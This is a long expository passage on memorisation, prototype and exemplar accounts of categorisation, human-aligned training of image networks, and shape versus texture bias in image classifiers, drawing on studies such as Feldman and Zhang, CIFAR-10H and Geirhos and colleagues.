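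Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its penultimate-layer vectors, and trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the images. Only 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. The frozen vectors of unusual images were already close to those of their category, so a new last layer labelled them correctly even when it hadn't been trained on them. Most of the memorisation had therefore happened in the earlier layers. Other experiments have found it in other parts of the network, and *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about where it happens.

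### Why rare subtypes make memorisation worthwhile

Feldman argues that accurate classifiers need to memorise rare examples. A category such as "bird" consists of many subtypes, for example different species photographed from different angles. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail, so some subtypes will appear exactly once in a dataset. Feldman assumes that the learner cannot work out the label of such an image from the rest of the data, and that learning its label helps with other images of the same subtype.

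Whether memorising the image is worthwhile depends on how common its subtype really is. A subtype with a frequency of about 1/n will probably turn up again, while one that is a hundred times rarer probably won't. The learner cannot tell which it has seen, but it can average over the possibilities. If α is the frequency of a subtype, the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once is

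τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over all subtypes. Suppose there are 100 subtypes with a frequency of 1/(100n) for every one with a frequency of 1/n. A subtype of the more common kind has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and a subtype of the rarer kind has a chance of about 1%. Since the rarer ones are so numerous, 73% of the images that appear once belong to them. Even so, τ is about 0.28/n, so ignoring such an image costs 0.28/n in expected accuracy if the learner would otherwise get the subtype wrong. Memorising it costs nothing when the labels are correct. The best policy is to memorise all of them, including the 73% that will hardly ever be useful.

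Feldman proves that any learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for each training image that is the only one of its subtype and that the learner gets wrong. He gives an example with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training images, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subtype is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the images are then the only one of their subtype, and τ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training images. With ten equally common categories, a learner that fails to fit those images has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

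The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an image is the only one of its subtype, its label is the best guess, even though such labels are sometimes wrong. But if the dataset contains many similar images with a different label, memorising the exception can do harm.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that a learner can infer nothing about a rare subtype from the others. A network that has seen many birds may recognise a new species at first sight. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's pairs show that real datasets contain images of the kind the theory requires, but they don't show that the frequencies of these images follow Feldman's model.

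Useful rare images may also be separable from noise. *APEX* (2026) cites 2021 work by D'souza and colleagues in which unusual but valid examples and noisy ones behaved differently during training. This is compatible with Feldman's claim that a single example doesn't show how common its subtype is. A training procedure that tracks how each example is learned might avoid memorising some wrong labels, but it still couldn't predict which valid rare examples will come up again.

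### When rare subtypes become common

Feldman's theorem assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If rare subtypes become more common, the benefit of memorising them rises in proportion. The CIFAR-100 results can be used to estimate this effect roughly. Suppose the kinds of image in the 888 test images made up half of the new data instead of 8.88%, and accuracy on each kind stayed the same. A network trained on all the images would then reach about 74% accuracy, and one trained without the influential images about 61%, a gap of 13 points instead of 2.5. This overstates the effect for rare images in general, because Feldman and Zhang chose these test images because classifying them correctly depended on a memorised example.

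Such a shift also changes which examples are worth memorising. A photograph of a very rare subtype is almost useless under the training distribution, but it may be the only example that helps the network where that subtype is common. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing a network or protecting the privacy of individual training examples, will harm under-represented groups most. A test set with the same proportions as the training data would largely hide that harm.

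The closest direct test is in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). Zhou, Ma and Ge trained networks to add the digits in three MNIST images. Low digits were common and high digits rare. In 32,000 training examples, 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times, and they varied the number of 9s. Every test example contained at least one 9. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, although most of the test combinations had never occurred in training. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse.

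In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues took ten handwritten characters from other alphabets, assigned each a value from 0 to 9, and showed one image of each, only once. The test examples combined two of those images. A network that added separate predictions for the three images had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, which kept it from fitting the training data so closely, raised the loss to 2.87. The network that mixed the images had a loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay. Memorising a rare item helped these networks only if their design let them reuse it in a new combination.

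Zhou and colleagues also explain why one occurrence can be enough. Suppose the network has already learned from other examples that two of the images are worth 3 and 4, and the total is 12. The unknown character must then be worth 5. If the total contains noise, the estimate contains the same noise. The experiment doesn't show that one example is enough to recognise new members of a rare category, because it tested the networks on the same images they had memorised. The experiment with 9s did use new images, but those networks were trained on more examples.

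Memorisation can also make a broken correlation worse. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that networks often learn a simple pattern that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. In the earlier example of the portable X-ray machine, a network could learn that the machine's mark means pneumonia and memorise the few patients for whom this is wrong. The training loss would then be close to zero, so further training would do little to teach the network what fluid in the lung looks like. Having memorised those few patients would be of little use at a hospital where the mark is uninformative. Bayat and colleagues propose using predictions on held-out data to detect such memorisation and to adjust the network's scores during training, so that it learns a more robust pattern.

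### Rules and exemplars in transformers

A language model can use information stored in its weights during training or information given in its prompt. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, generalise in the same way from both.

Their test uses items with two features. The first is A or B and the second is X or W. The network sees three of the four combinations:

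| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| AX | 1 |
| AW | 1 |
| BW | 2 |
| BX | not shown |

The first feature alone is enough to predict all the labels, so a network that follows the simplest rule gives BX the label 2. BX is equally similar to AX and BW, sharing one feature with each, so a network that compares whole items chooses labels 1 and 2 equally often. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the others to make the two labels equally frequent, and found the same pattern without this repetition. They also included a third label with its own items to distinguish an even split between labels 1 and 2 from random guessing.

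In the first experiment, each item was a list of 64 random-looking numbers, 32 per feature, so that neither feature was easier to learn. Transformers that learned the labels during training, and were tested with nothing relevant in the prompt, gave BX the label 2 every time in all ten training runs. Chan and colleagues also trained transformers to pick up new labels from the prompt, using tasks that either strategy could solve, and then put the three combinations in the prompt. These networks split evenly between labels 1 and 2. Transformers thus followed a rule when the information was in their weights, but compared exemplars when it was in the prompt.

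Language models trained on ordinary text behaved differently. In one version, the prompt labelled a red triangle and a red square "hib" and a blue square "fep", six times each in shuffled order, and the model had to label a blue triangle. Colour determines the labels, so the rule gives "fep". A model might also answer "fep" because it is biased towards colour, so Chan and colleagues compared its answers with those it gave to a control prompt without the red square, where colour and shape predict the labels equally well. They counted only the increase over the control as evidence of rule-following. A model with 70 billion parameters showed such an increase both when colour determined the labels and when shape did. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a smaller increase, and a 1-billion-parameter model showed almost none.

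Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, and that only large models learn them well enough to apply them to a prompt. Their evidence is that small transformers also followed rules from the prompt after training on sequences that required it, whereas making those transformers larger did not have this effect. They could not vary the language models' training text, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also could not test how those models generalise from their weights.

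*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that people often depart from rules in language use and that patterns sensitive to similarity, frequency and context can account for linguistic generalisation, with strict rules as a limiting case. On that view, the increase with model size might occur because larger models are better at identifying which features matter in a given context. An exemplar model could behave in the same way with a larger attention weight on colour in the formula from the first section. With all the weight on colour, it would also answer "fep".

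Chan and colleagues found rule-following from weights in a task where a single feature explained every label, so there were no exceptions to memorise. Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise a third of their training images, but their images were photographs, many of which no simple pattern covers. Both results fit the behaviour that Bayat and colleagues describe, in which a network learns a simple pattern where one works and remembers individual cases where none does.

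### Why the two accounts are hard to tell apart

In 2026, Jian and Manning inferred that GPT-2 small, an early language model, learns abstractions first, because it distinguished classes of verb before it distinguished the verbs within each class. During training, they followed its predictions of the next word after verbs such as "give" and "sell", which often take a recipient, and after verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk". The predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs within a class did.

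Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced this order with simulated learners that had no abstractions at all. Each learner kept separate word counts for each of 71 verbs and shared nothing between verbs. After n observations of a verb, it estimated the probability of a word t as

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words, and k controls how cautious the learner is. With k = 0.001, a single observation raises the estimate for the observed word from 0.001 to 0.5. With k = 1, it raises it only to 0.002.

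When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 98 to 99% of simulations. When k was 1, differences between the classes came first in 70% and differences between individual verbs in 17%. Jian and Manning's definitions of the two events explain this. They counted the classes as distinct once verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, but counted verbs within a class as distinct only when the average distance between them passed a fixed threshold. A cautious learner's estimates stay close together for a long time, so it can meet the relative criterion well before the absolute one.

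Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that the order of learning cannot establish that GPT-2 has abstractions, not that it lacks them. A better test would use a verb that hardly appears in the learner's training data. Their simulated learners would have no information about the verb, while a learner that represents verb classes could predict much of its behaviour from one sentence. Even that test may be inconclusive. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) tested BERT, another early language model, using made-up words in single sentences, and concluded that a learner that encodes its training examples can still behave as if it had abstract word classes.

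The answer can also depend on when in training researchers test the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence it is given, which also works for new chains, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use what it remembers of that chain. With an intermediate number of training chains, networks first estimated the probabilities and later shifted towards using remembered chains, as they overfitted to the training set. The participants in the cartoon animal experiment described earlier shifted in the opposite direction, towards prototypes.

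Some models combine the prototype and exemplar accounts. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) simulated classic experiments with Cobweb, a program that arranges concepts in a tree from broad groups down to small clusters of examples. After training on fictional people described by features such as age and education, Cobweb classified the unseen prototypes more accurately than the examples it had studied, as people do. It also fitted data from Medin and Schaffer's experiments, which favour exemplars, as well as or better than earlier models. Success on either kind of experiment is therefore weak evidence that a learner stores only averages or only examples.

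Pedro Domingos made the most general claim for the exemplar side in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine stores training examples and classifies a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to them. Domingos's result rests on how a network learns. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, and those changes also affect the network's output f(x) for any other input x. For a very small step, the change in f(x) is proportional to

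− Σ gᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss on training example i increases with the network's output for it. The similarity k(x, xᵢ) measures how far the outputs for x and xᵢ depend on the same weights in the same way. Adding up all the steps gives the final output as the initial output plus a sum of contributions from the training examples.

The result holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. The similarity changes as the weights change and depends on the whole course of training, so we cannot use it to predict a network's behaviour before training. It also need not match any resemblance a person would see. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions, can generalise to test data that share no features with the training data.

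Nor does a sum over examples rule out prototypes. If P is the average of n training vectors x₁ to xₙ, then for any new vector h

P · h = (x₁ · h + x₂ · h + … + xₙ · h) / n

A classifier that compares new inputs only with category averages is therefore also a kernel machine over its training examples, so Domingos's description fits it as well as it fits a network that remembers a single unusual bee.

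## Human and network categories compared on photographs

Psychologists have mostly tested the prototype and exemplar theories on invented items such as dot patterns and cartoon animals, because both theories need a position for each item on some set of dimensions. For photographs of real animals, nobody knows which dimensions people use. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took the positions from neural networks and tested which theory best predicts how people classify photographs.

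### Half a million judgments

The CIFAR-10H dataset records how people classified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, 1,000 from each of its ten categories. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise even when enlarged. The researchers recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels. Excluding 14 people who failed attention checks left 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image.

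On average, people chose the CIFAR-10 label 95% of the time. In the journal version of their study, Battleday and colleagues (2020) report that people were unanimous on about 34% of the images and strongly divided on about 200. Most confusions were between dogs and cats, horses and deer, or cars and trucks. If 40 of 50 people call a blurred animal a cat and 10 call it a dog, a model of human categories must predict both that split and the most common label.

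### Prototypes and exemplars fitted to people's choices

Battleday and colleagues took vectors for the images from four sources. Two were networks trained on CIFAR-10's labels: AlexNet, an older design that classified 82% of the test images correctly, and DenseNet, which reached 93%. For comparison, they also used histograms of edge directions (HOG), which are computed with a fixed formula, and BiGAN, a network that learned to generate images without labels. The vectors had 1,024 numbers for AlexNet, 456 for DenseNet, 324 for HOG and 64 for BiGAN.

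In each of these spaces they fitted prototype and exemplar models to the human judgments. The formulas were close to those in the first section, but used squared distances and an extra parameter for how decisively people choose the most similar category. In the plain prototype model, that parameter was the only thing to fit. More flexible models also learned a weight v for each dimension, so that the distance from an image's vector h to the average μ(k) of category k became

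d(k) = v₁(h₁ − μ₁(k))² + v₂(h₂ − μ₂(k))² + … + vₙ(hₙ − μₙ(k))²

One version used the same weights for all categories, and another gave each category its own, which for DenseNet meant 4,560 weights.

Such weights can reverse a decision without changing the category averages. Suppose an image differs from the average dog by 1 on the first dimension and 3 on the second, and from the average cat by 2 and 1. With equal weights of 1, the distances are 10 to the dog and 5 to the cat, and the model gives "dog" a probability of less than 0.01. Lowering the second dimension's weight to 0.1, because people pay little attention to it, changes the distances to 1.9 and 4.1 and raises the probability of "dog" to 0.90.

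The fit depended more on the source of the vectors than on the theory of categorisation. Models using AlexNet or DenseNet vectors had roughly half the misfit of those using HOG or BiGAN, and DenseNet gave the best fits. For each set of vectors, the best model belonged to the prototype family. The weighted exemplar model fitted about as well as the networks' own output probabilities. The plain prototype model, which used category averages without fitted weights, fitted worse than those probabilities for both trained networks.

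The journal version added a fifth space, the raw pixels, and concluded more cautiously that prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. Battleday and colleagues also ran simulations to find out why exemplar models had usually done better in the laboratory. For complicated categories with few dimensions, the exemplar model's advantage grew with the number of training examples. With many dimensions, both models did equally well, because there are more ways for a flat boundary to separate the categories. The success of prototype models on photographs is weak evidence that people store averages, because an exemplar memory would produce much the same choices in a space of several hundred dimensions.

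The choice of spaces also favours prototype models, as Battleday and colleagues acknowledge, because AlexNet and DenseNet learned vectors that a linear final layer can separate. They point out that prototype models were also competitive on raw pixels and HOG features, which no one had designed for linear boundaries.

### What the fit leaves open about the network

The 2019 preprint included a prototype model that did not use category averages. This hyperplane model learned a flat boundary between each pair of categories directly from the human judgments. With the two trained networks, it fitted people's choices as well as the weighted averages did, and with HOG and BiGAN it fitted them better. However, it lost its lead over the networks' outputs once Battleday and colleagues penalised models for having many parameters. A good fit by a "prototype model" in this study therefore means that flat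 boundaries are enough to predict people's choices, but it doesn't show that category averages have any special role.

The fitted weights also describe people, not the network. AlexNet and DenseNet learned from one label per image, so only the fitted psychological models had information about which images people disagree on. When most people agreed about an image, DenseNet's outputs predicted their answers about as well as the psychological models did. The models' advantage came from ambiguous images. The best prototype model identified people's second most common answer 3% more often than the network's outputs and 2% more often than the exemplar model.

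DenseNet's vectors thus contain information about human uncertainty that its last layer does not pass on. The fitted models work like the linear probes described earlier, which can detect information that the network doesn't use. Finding out how the network classifies images would require fitting the same models to its own classifications of new images. A 2021 review by the same researchers, *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, reports that in studies of similarity judgments, too, the models that fit people best are those that are free to transform the network's features.

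### The most typical dog

Disagreement about the label is only an indirect sign that a photograph is a poor example of its category. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) describes two standard ways to measure how typical people consider each member of a category. In the first, people list as many members as they can in a short time, usually 30 seconds, and researchers count how many people name each one. In the second, people rate how typical each member is on a scale, for example from 1 to 7. People rate a golden retriever as a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua.

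In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (2015), Brenden Lake and colleagues reported that image classifiers can predict such ratings from the pixels of a photograph. One possible measure of typicality is the strength of the network's response for the category. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021) disputes this measure. In experiments with two ImageNet networks, images with the same response could look very different, while images at the same distance from the category's prototype looked about equally representative. Images looked less typical as that distance grew.

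The two measures can disagree because the network's last step is linear. Suppose a network has two penultimate units, the weights for "dog" are (1, 0) and the average dog lies at (2, 0). Images at (2, 0) and (2, 5) both get a score of 2, though the first lies exactly on the average and the second is 5 units away. Images at (1, 0) and (3, 0) are equally far from the average but get scores of 1 and 3. The score rises as an image has more of whatever separates dogs from other categories, so an exaggerated dog can score higher than an average one.

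Filus and Domańska (2025) extended the question to 42 ImageNet networks of varied design in *What is the doggest dog?*. They developed methods for finding each network's prototypes and "anti-prototypes", the most and least typical examples of a category, and concluded that the networks' perception of typicality resembles that of people. Evidence for a prototype representation has to come from how closely the ranking of images between these extremes follows human ratings. The extremes alone are not evidence, because some image's representation will always be nearest the category average and another's farthest from it, even in a network that memorised every image separately.

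### Training on human uncertainty

People's judgments may contain information that ordinary labels lack, which could help a network generalise better. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* by training networks on the CIFAR-10H answers.

An ordinary label assigns all the probability to one category. Peterson and colleagues replaced it with the proportions of people who chose each category, so that the loss for one image became

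− Σ p(k) ln q(k)

where p(k) is the share of people who chose category k and q(k) is the network's probability for it. Take an image that 80% of people call a cat and 20% a dog. A network that gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.001 has a loss of 1.39, while one that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. With the ordinary label "cat", the losses would be 0.01 and 0.22, so training would favour the overconfident network.

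The researchers trained eight convolutional network designs on 9,000 images at a time, once with ordinary labels and once with the human proportions, then tested the networks on images increasingly unlike the training data. The nearest set was CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which these networks had not seen. The farthest, ImageNet-Far, consisted of shrunken ImageNet photographs of animals and vehicles related to the ten categories. For example, ibexes and gazelles counted as deer, and zebras as horses.

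Human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. Accuracy improved for every network on every test set. The gain was larger on the more distant images, as Peterson and colleagues emphasise, but the networks also made far more errors there. The share of errors that human labels removed did not grow, at about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet-Far.

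The effect on confidence was larger. The cross-entropy loss against the correct labels fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.7 to 0.5) and by 38% on ImageNet-Far (from 2.9 to 1.8). Networks trained on human answers were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which makes their remaining errors easier to catch.

Any training that spreads probability over several labels might reduce overconfidence in this way. To check this, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained them further in several ways, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. One alternative, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels and needs no human judgments. Another averaged the human answers within each category, so every cat image had the same label probabilities. The table gives the cross-entropy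 loss (lower is better) for three of the eight networks on the v4 version of CIFAR-10.1.

| Further training | VGG | ResNet preact | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Human answers averaged over the category | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| One human answer per image, redrawn each epoch | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

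All the methods that used human answers beat ordinary labels. However, the proportions of human answers for individual images did worse than mixup in one network and worse than the category averages in two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about which categories people confuse, such as cats with dogs more than cats with trucks, and this takes far fewer judgments to measure. Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from human labels in this comparison, but they did not test the alternatives on ImageNet-Far, so it remains open whether human judgments are better than mixup under a large shift.

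They also attacked the networks with small pixel changes calculated to cause errors. Under a one-step attack, networks trained on human answers were more accurate than those trained on ordinary labels in five of the eight designs, equal in one and less accurate in two. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. A stronger attack, which repeats such steps, reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels and 1% for those trained on human answers.

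### Reorganising a network by human similarity judgments

CIFAR-10H covers only ten categories, so its answers don't show how a dog relates to a starfish or a sofa. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used a broader kind of judgment in a *Nature* paper of November 2025. Two of them, Lampinen and Greff of Google DeepMind, describe the work in a post on the company's website, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025).

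The judgments come from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. The remaining two are the ones the person considers most similar. A network can do the same task by pairing the two images with the closest vectors and picking the third. For a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks both pick the cake. For a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute such errors to superficial features like background colour and texture. They found these errors in both image classifiers and models trained without labels.

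An existing dataset, THINGS, contains millions of human odd-one-out choices, but they involve only a few thousand images. Large vision models trained directly on so few images soon overfit and lost earlier abilities. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze SigLIP-SO400M, a large pretrained vision model, and trained a small linear adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices in THINGS. The frozen model kept its earlier abilities.
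2. They used the adapted model, the teacher, to make odd-one-out choices for a million ImageNet images. This produced AligNet, a dataset of millions of artificial judgments.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, on AligNet. With so many different images, overfitting was no longer a problem, and training could change all of a student's weights.

The student models' vectors moved according to the human hierarchy of categories, although no one had given the models that hierarchy. The vectors for two dogs of the same breed moved closer together, while those for an owl and a truck moved apart. The students agreed with people considerably more often than the original models did, both on odd-one-out tasks and on arranging many images by similarity. They were also more uncertain about the choices that took people longer.

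Lampinen and Greff report that the students were better at learning a new category from a single image and more accurate under distribution shift. A plausible reason is that training on human judgments made their vectors depend less on the background. If a network places a fox near a starfish because their backgrounds match, changing the background will move the fox's vector, whereas people group the fox with the cat whatever is behind them.

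Comparing the original and retrained models cannot establish that learning human preferences caused the improvement, because the students also learned from a powerful teacher, and copying a better model can improve a network by itself. Training the same students on choices made by SigLIP-SO400M without the adapter would separate the two effects. Nearly all the judgments in AligNet are the teacher's predictions of what people would choose, so if those predictions are wrong for a kind of image missing from THINGS, the students learn the mistake.

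### Do networks converge on human categories anyway?

Peterson and Muttenthaler and their colleagues made networks more human-like by adding human data, but some researchers expect much of this similarity to emerge without it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes certain categories natural, because a small amount of information about an object is enough to predict most of what matters about it at a distance. Different minds that learn about the same world should then arrive at similar concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks increasingly share one representation of reality as they improve. Their main evidence is that more capable vision models are more alike in which images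 they represent as similar, and that better language models match vision models more closely.

*Natural Categories Update*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the extreme claim that any concept a person can recall from a few words or pictures also has a place in a trained network's vector space, and that researchers can transfer it from one network to another. The essay's evidence is textual inversion, a technique that uses a few pictures of an object or an artistic style to find the point in an image model's vector space that represents it. The essay argues that the model must already have had the concept, because so few pictures are enough.

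One reader replied that the correspondence between human and network categories is easy to explain for models trained on human-made data, because people choose what to photograph and how to describe it. A model that learns those data well would therefore tend to divide the world as people do. The reader expected the correspondence to be weaker in systems such as MuZero, which learns games by playing against itself. Networks that learn from similar collections of photographs may also agree with each other, either because the world has natural categories or because the collections have the same human biases.

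Direct comparisons with people give mixed support for convergence. On CIFAR-10H, the more accurate DenseNet predicted human choices better than AlexNet. But among the eight networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on ordinary labels, newer designs were not consistently closer to people. Shake-Shake, the best classifier of the eight, was not among the three that best matched human answers. The match was measured by a loss, where lower is closer, that penalises overconfidence, so a network could score badly even if its categories were human-like. The combined predictions of all eight networks matched people better than any single network's, with a loss of 0.41, but further training on human answers reduced the loss of several single networks to 0.28 or less.

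Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, compared two networks with simpler models of how people judge the similarity of objects. The networks, which had learned from pixels, explained the judgments better than models built from lists of object features, but no better than models built from the objects' categories alone. People's similarity judgments thus depend heavily on category membership.

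*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) measured how well networks account for activity in the human inferotemporal cortex. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variation than untrained ones, and reweighting their features to fit the brain data improved the match by another 124%. Training on ImageNet therefore produced many of the right features but did not weight them as the brain does. Similarly, the plain averages in CIFAR-10H needed fitted weights before they predicted people's choices well.

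Both sides can cite the adapter in Muttenthaler and colleagues' method. The adapter was small and linear and the model beneath it was frozen, so the model's vectors must already have contained the information needed to imitate people. But the model did not arrange images by that information on its own, and the adapter had to learn from human judgments which of it mattered.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objects to relying on convergence at all. He argues that training data define a category only for cases like those in the data, and that a classifier extends whatever boundary it learned to new cases. His example is a classifier that appears to distinguish wolves from huskies but detects snow, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. He argues that people often notice when a situation is new and reconsider which features matter. An ordinary classifier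 keeps the same definition until someone retrains it.

The wolf example shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. On ImageNet-Far, networks trained with ordinary labels assigned 49.4% of the images to the intended category, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten categories. They had learned something about deer and horses that carried over to related animals, though not reliably.

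The same test shows why similar vectors may not settle the dispute. Peterson and colleagues decided that a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer. Zebras belong to the horse family, but gazelles are more closely related to cattle. A network could represent hooves, stripes and horns exactly as people do and still draw the category boundaries differently, because CIFAR-10's photographs and labels don't determine whether "deer" means the zoological family or any slender animal with hooves.

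## Objects recognised by shape or by texture

A zebra has the outline of a horse but a striped coat that no horse has, so whether a classifier calls it a horse depends partly on whether it uses shape or texture. Psychologists had already studied this choice in children. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes their usual test. A participant sees an object with a made-up name, then chooses which of two other objects has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. As they develop, children start to choose the shape match, which helps them learn nouns faster.

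Early tests of networks compared shape with colour rather than texture, and their results conflicted. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that image networks were biased towards shape over colour. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on negatives, in which objects keep their shape but change colour. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic bias towards shape, because networks that were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs differed widely in accuracy on the negatives.

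### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also used 48 textures, three per category. An elephant texture was a close-up of skin, and a bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. They selected only objects and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. To combine them, they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

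Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The networks did so in 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four chose the texture more often. They were also much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, but this may only be because they had never seen such images in training.

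### Training on restyled photographs

Networks might ignore shape because they can classify ImageNet photographs without it. BagNet-9, a ResNet-50 modified to use only windows of 9 by 9 pixels, included the correct category in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on these restyled images, BagNet-9 reached only 10% on them by the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79%. This training also raised ResNet-50's shape preference from 22% to 81%. Since the network design was the same, its preference for texture must have come from the training data.

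Geirhos and colleagues also tested robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption. The table shows the error scores (lower is better) next to the accuracy on clean photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean photographs | Average corruption error | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Restyled | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 90.9 |
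| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 79.7 |

The network trained only on restyled images had a strong shape preference, but its average corruption error was no better than the ordinary network's. It was also much less accurate on clean photographs, so corruption reduced its accuracy less relative to that lower starting point. On a separate set of distortions, it outperformed the ordinary network on almost every type except blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the shape-based representation, arguing that noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines.

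Restyling also exposes a network to far more varied images, which could improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated this effect from that of shape bias by training a ResNet-18 on edge maps of 20 ImageNet categories. Edge maps are line drawings that keep an object's contours and remove its texture. The network trained on ordinary photographs classified 63 of 400 conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for the one trained with restyled photographs and 155 for the one trained with edge maps. Only the restyled photographs made the network considerably more robust to corruption.

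Mummadi and colleagues got the best robustness from another mixture, which blended restyled edge maps with the original photographs. Adding the photographs brought the textures back, which strongly reduced shape preference. They concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that the shape preference is a by-product. They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal signals. This considerably raised its shape preference or its robustness, depending on the images used. The network must therefore have already computed suitable features but given them little weight, much as DenseNet did with information about human uncertainty.

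### Objections to the conflict images

In 2025, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the test itself.

1. Style transfer copies more than texture. Colours, contours and parts of outlines come with it, so a "texture" answer may be a response to local shape.
2. The texture covers the whole image, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, which favours the texture.
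3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have led them to look for shapes.

One of Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiments supports the second objection. The networks' bias towards texture was weaker when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, although the researchers considered these images harder to interpret. The third objection is plausible but untested. Burgert and colleagues used written category names, but their experiment contained no conflict images.

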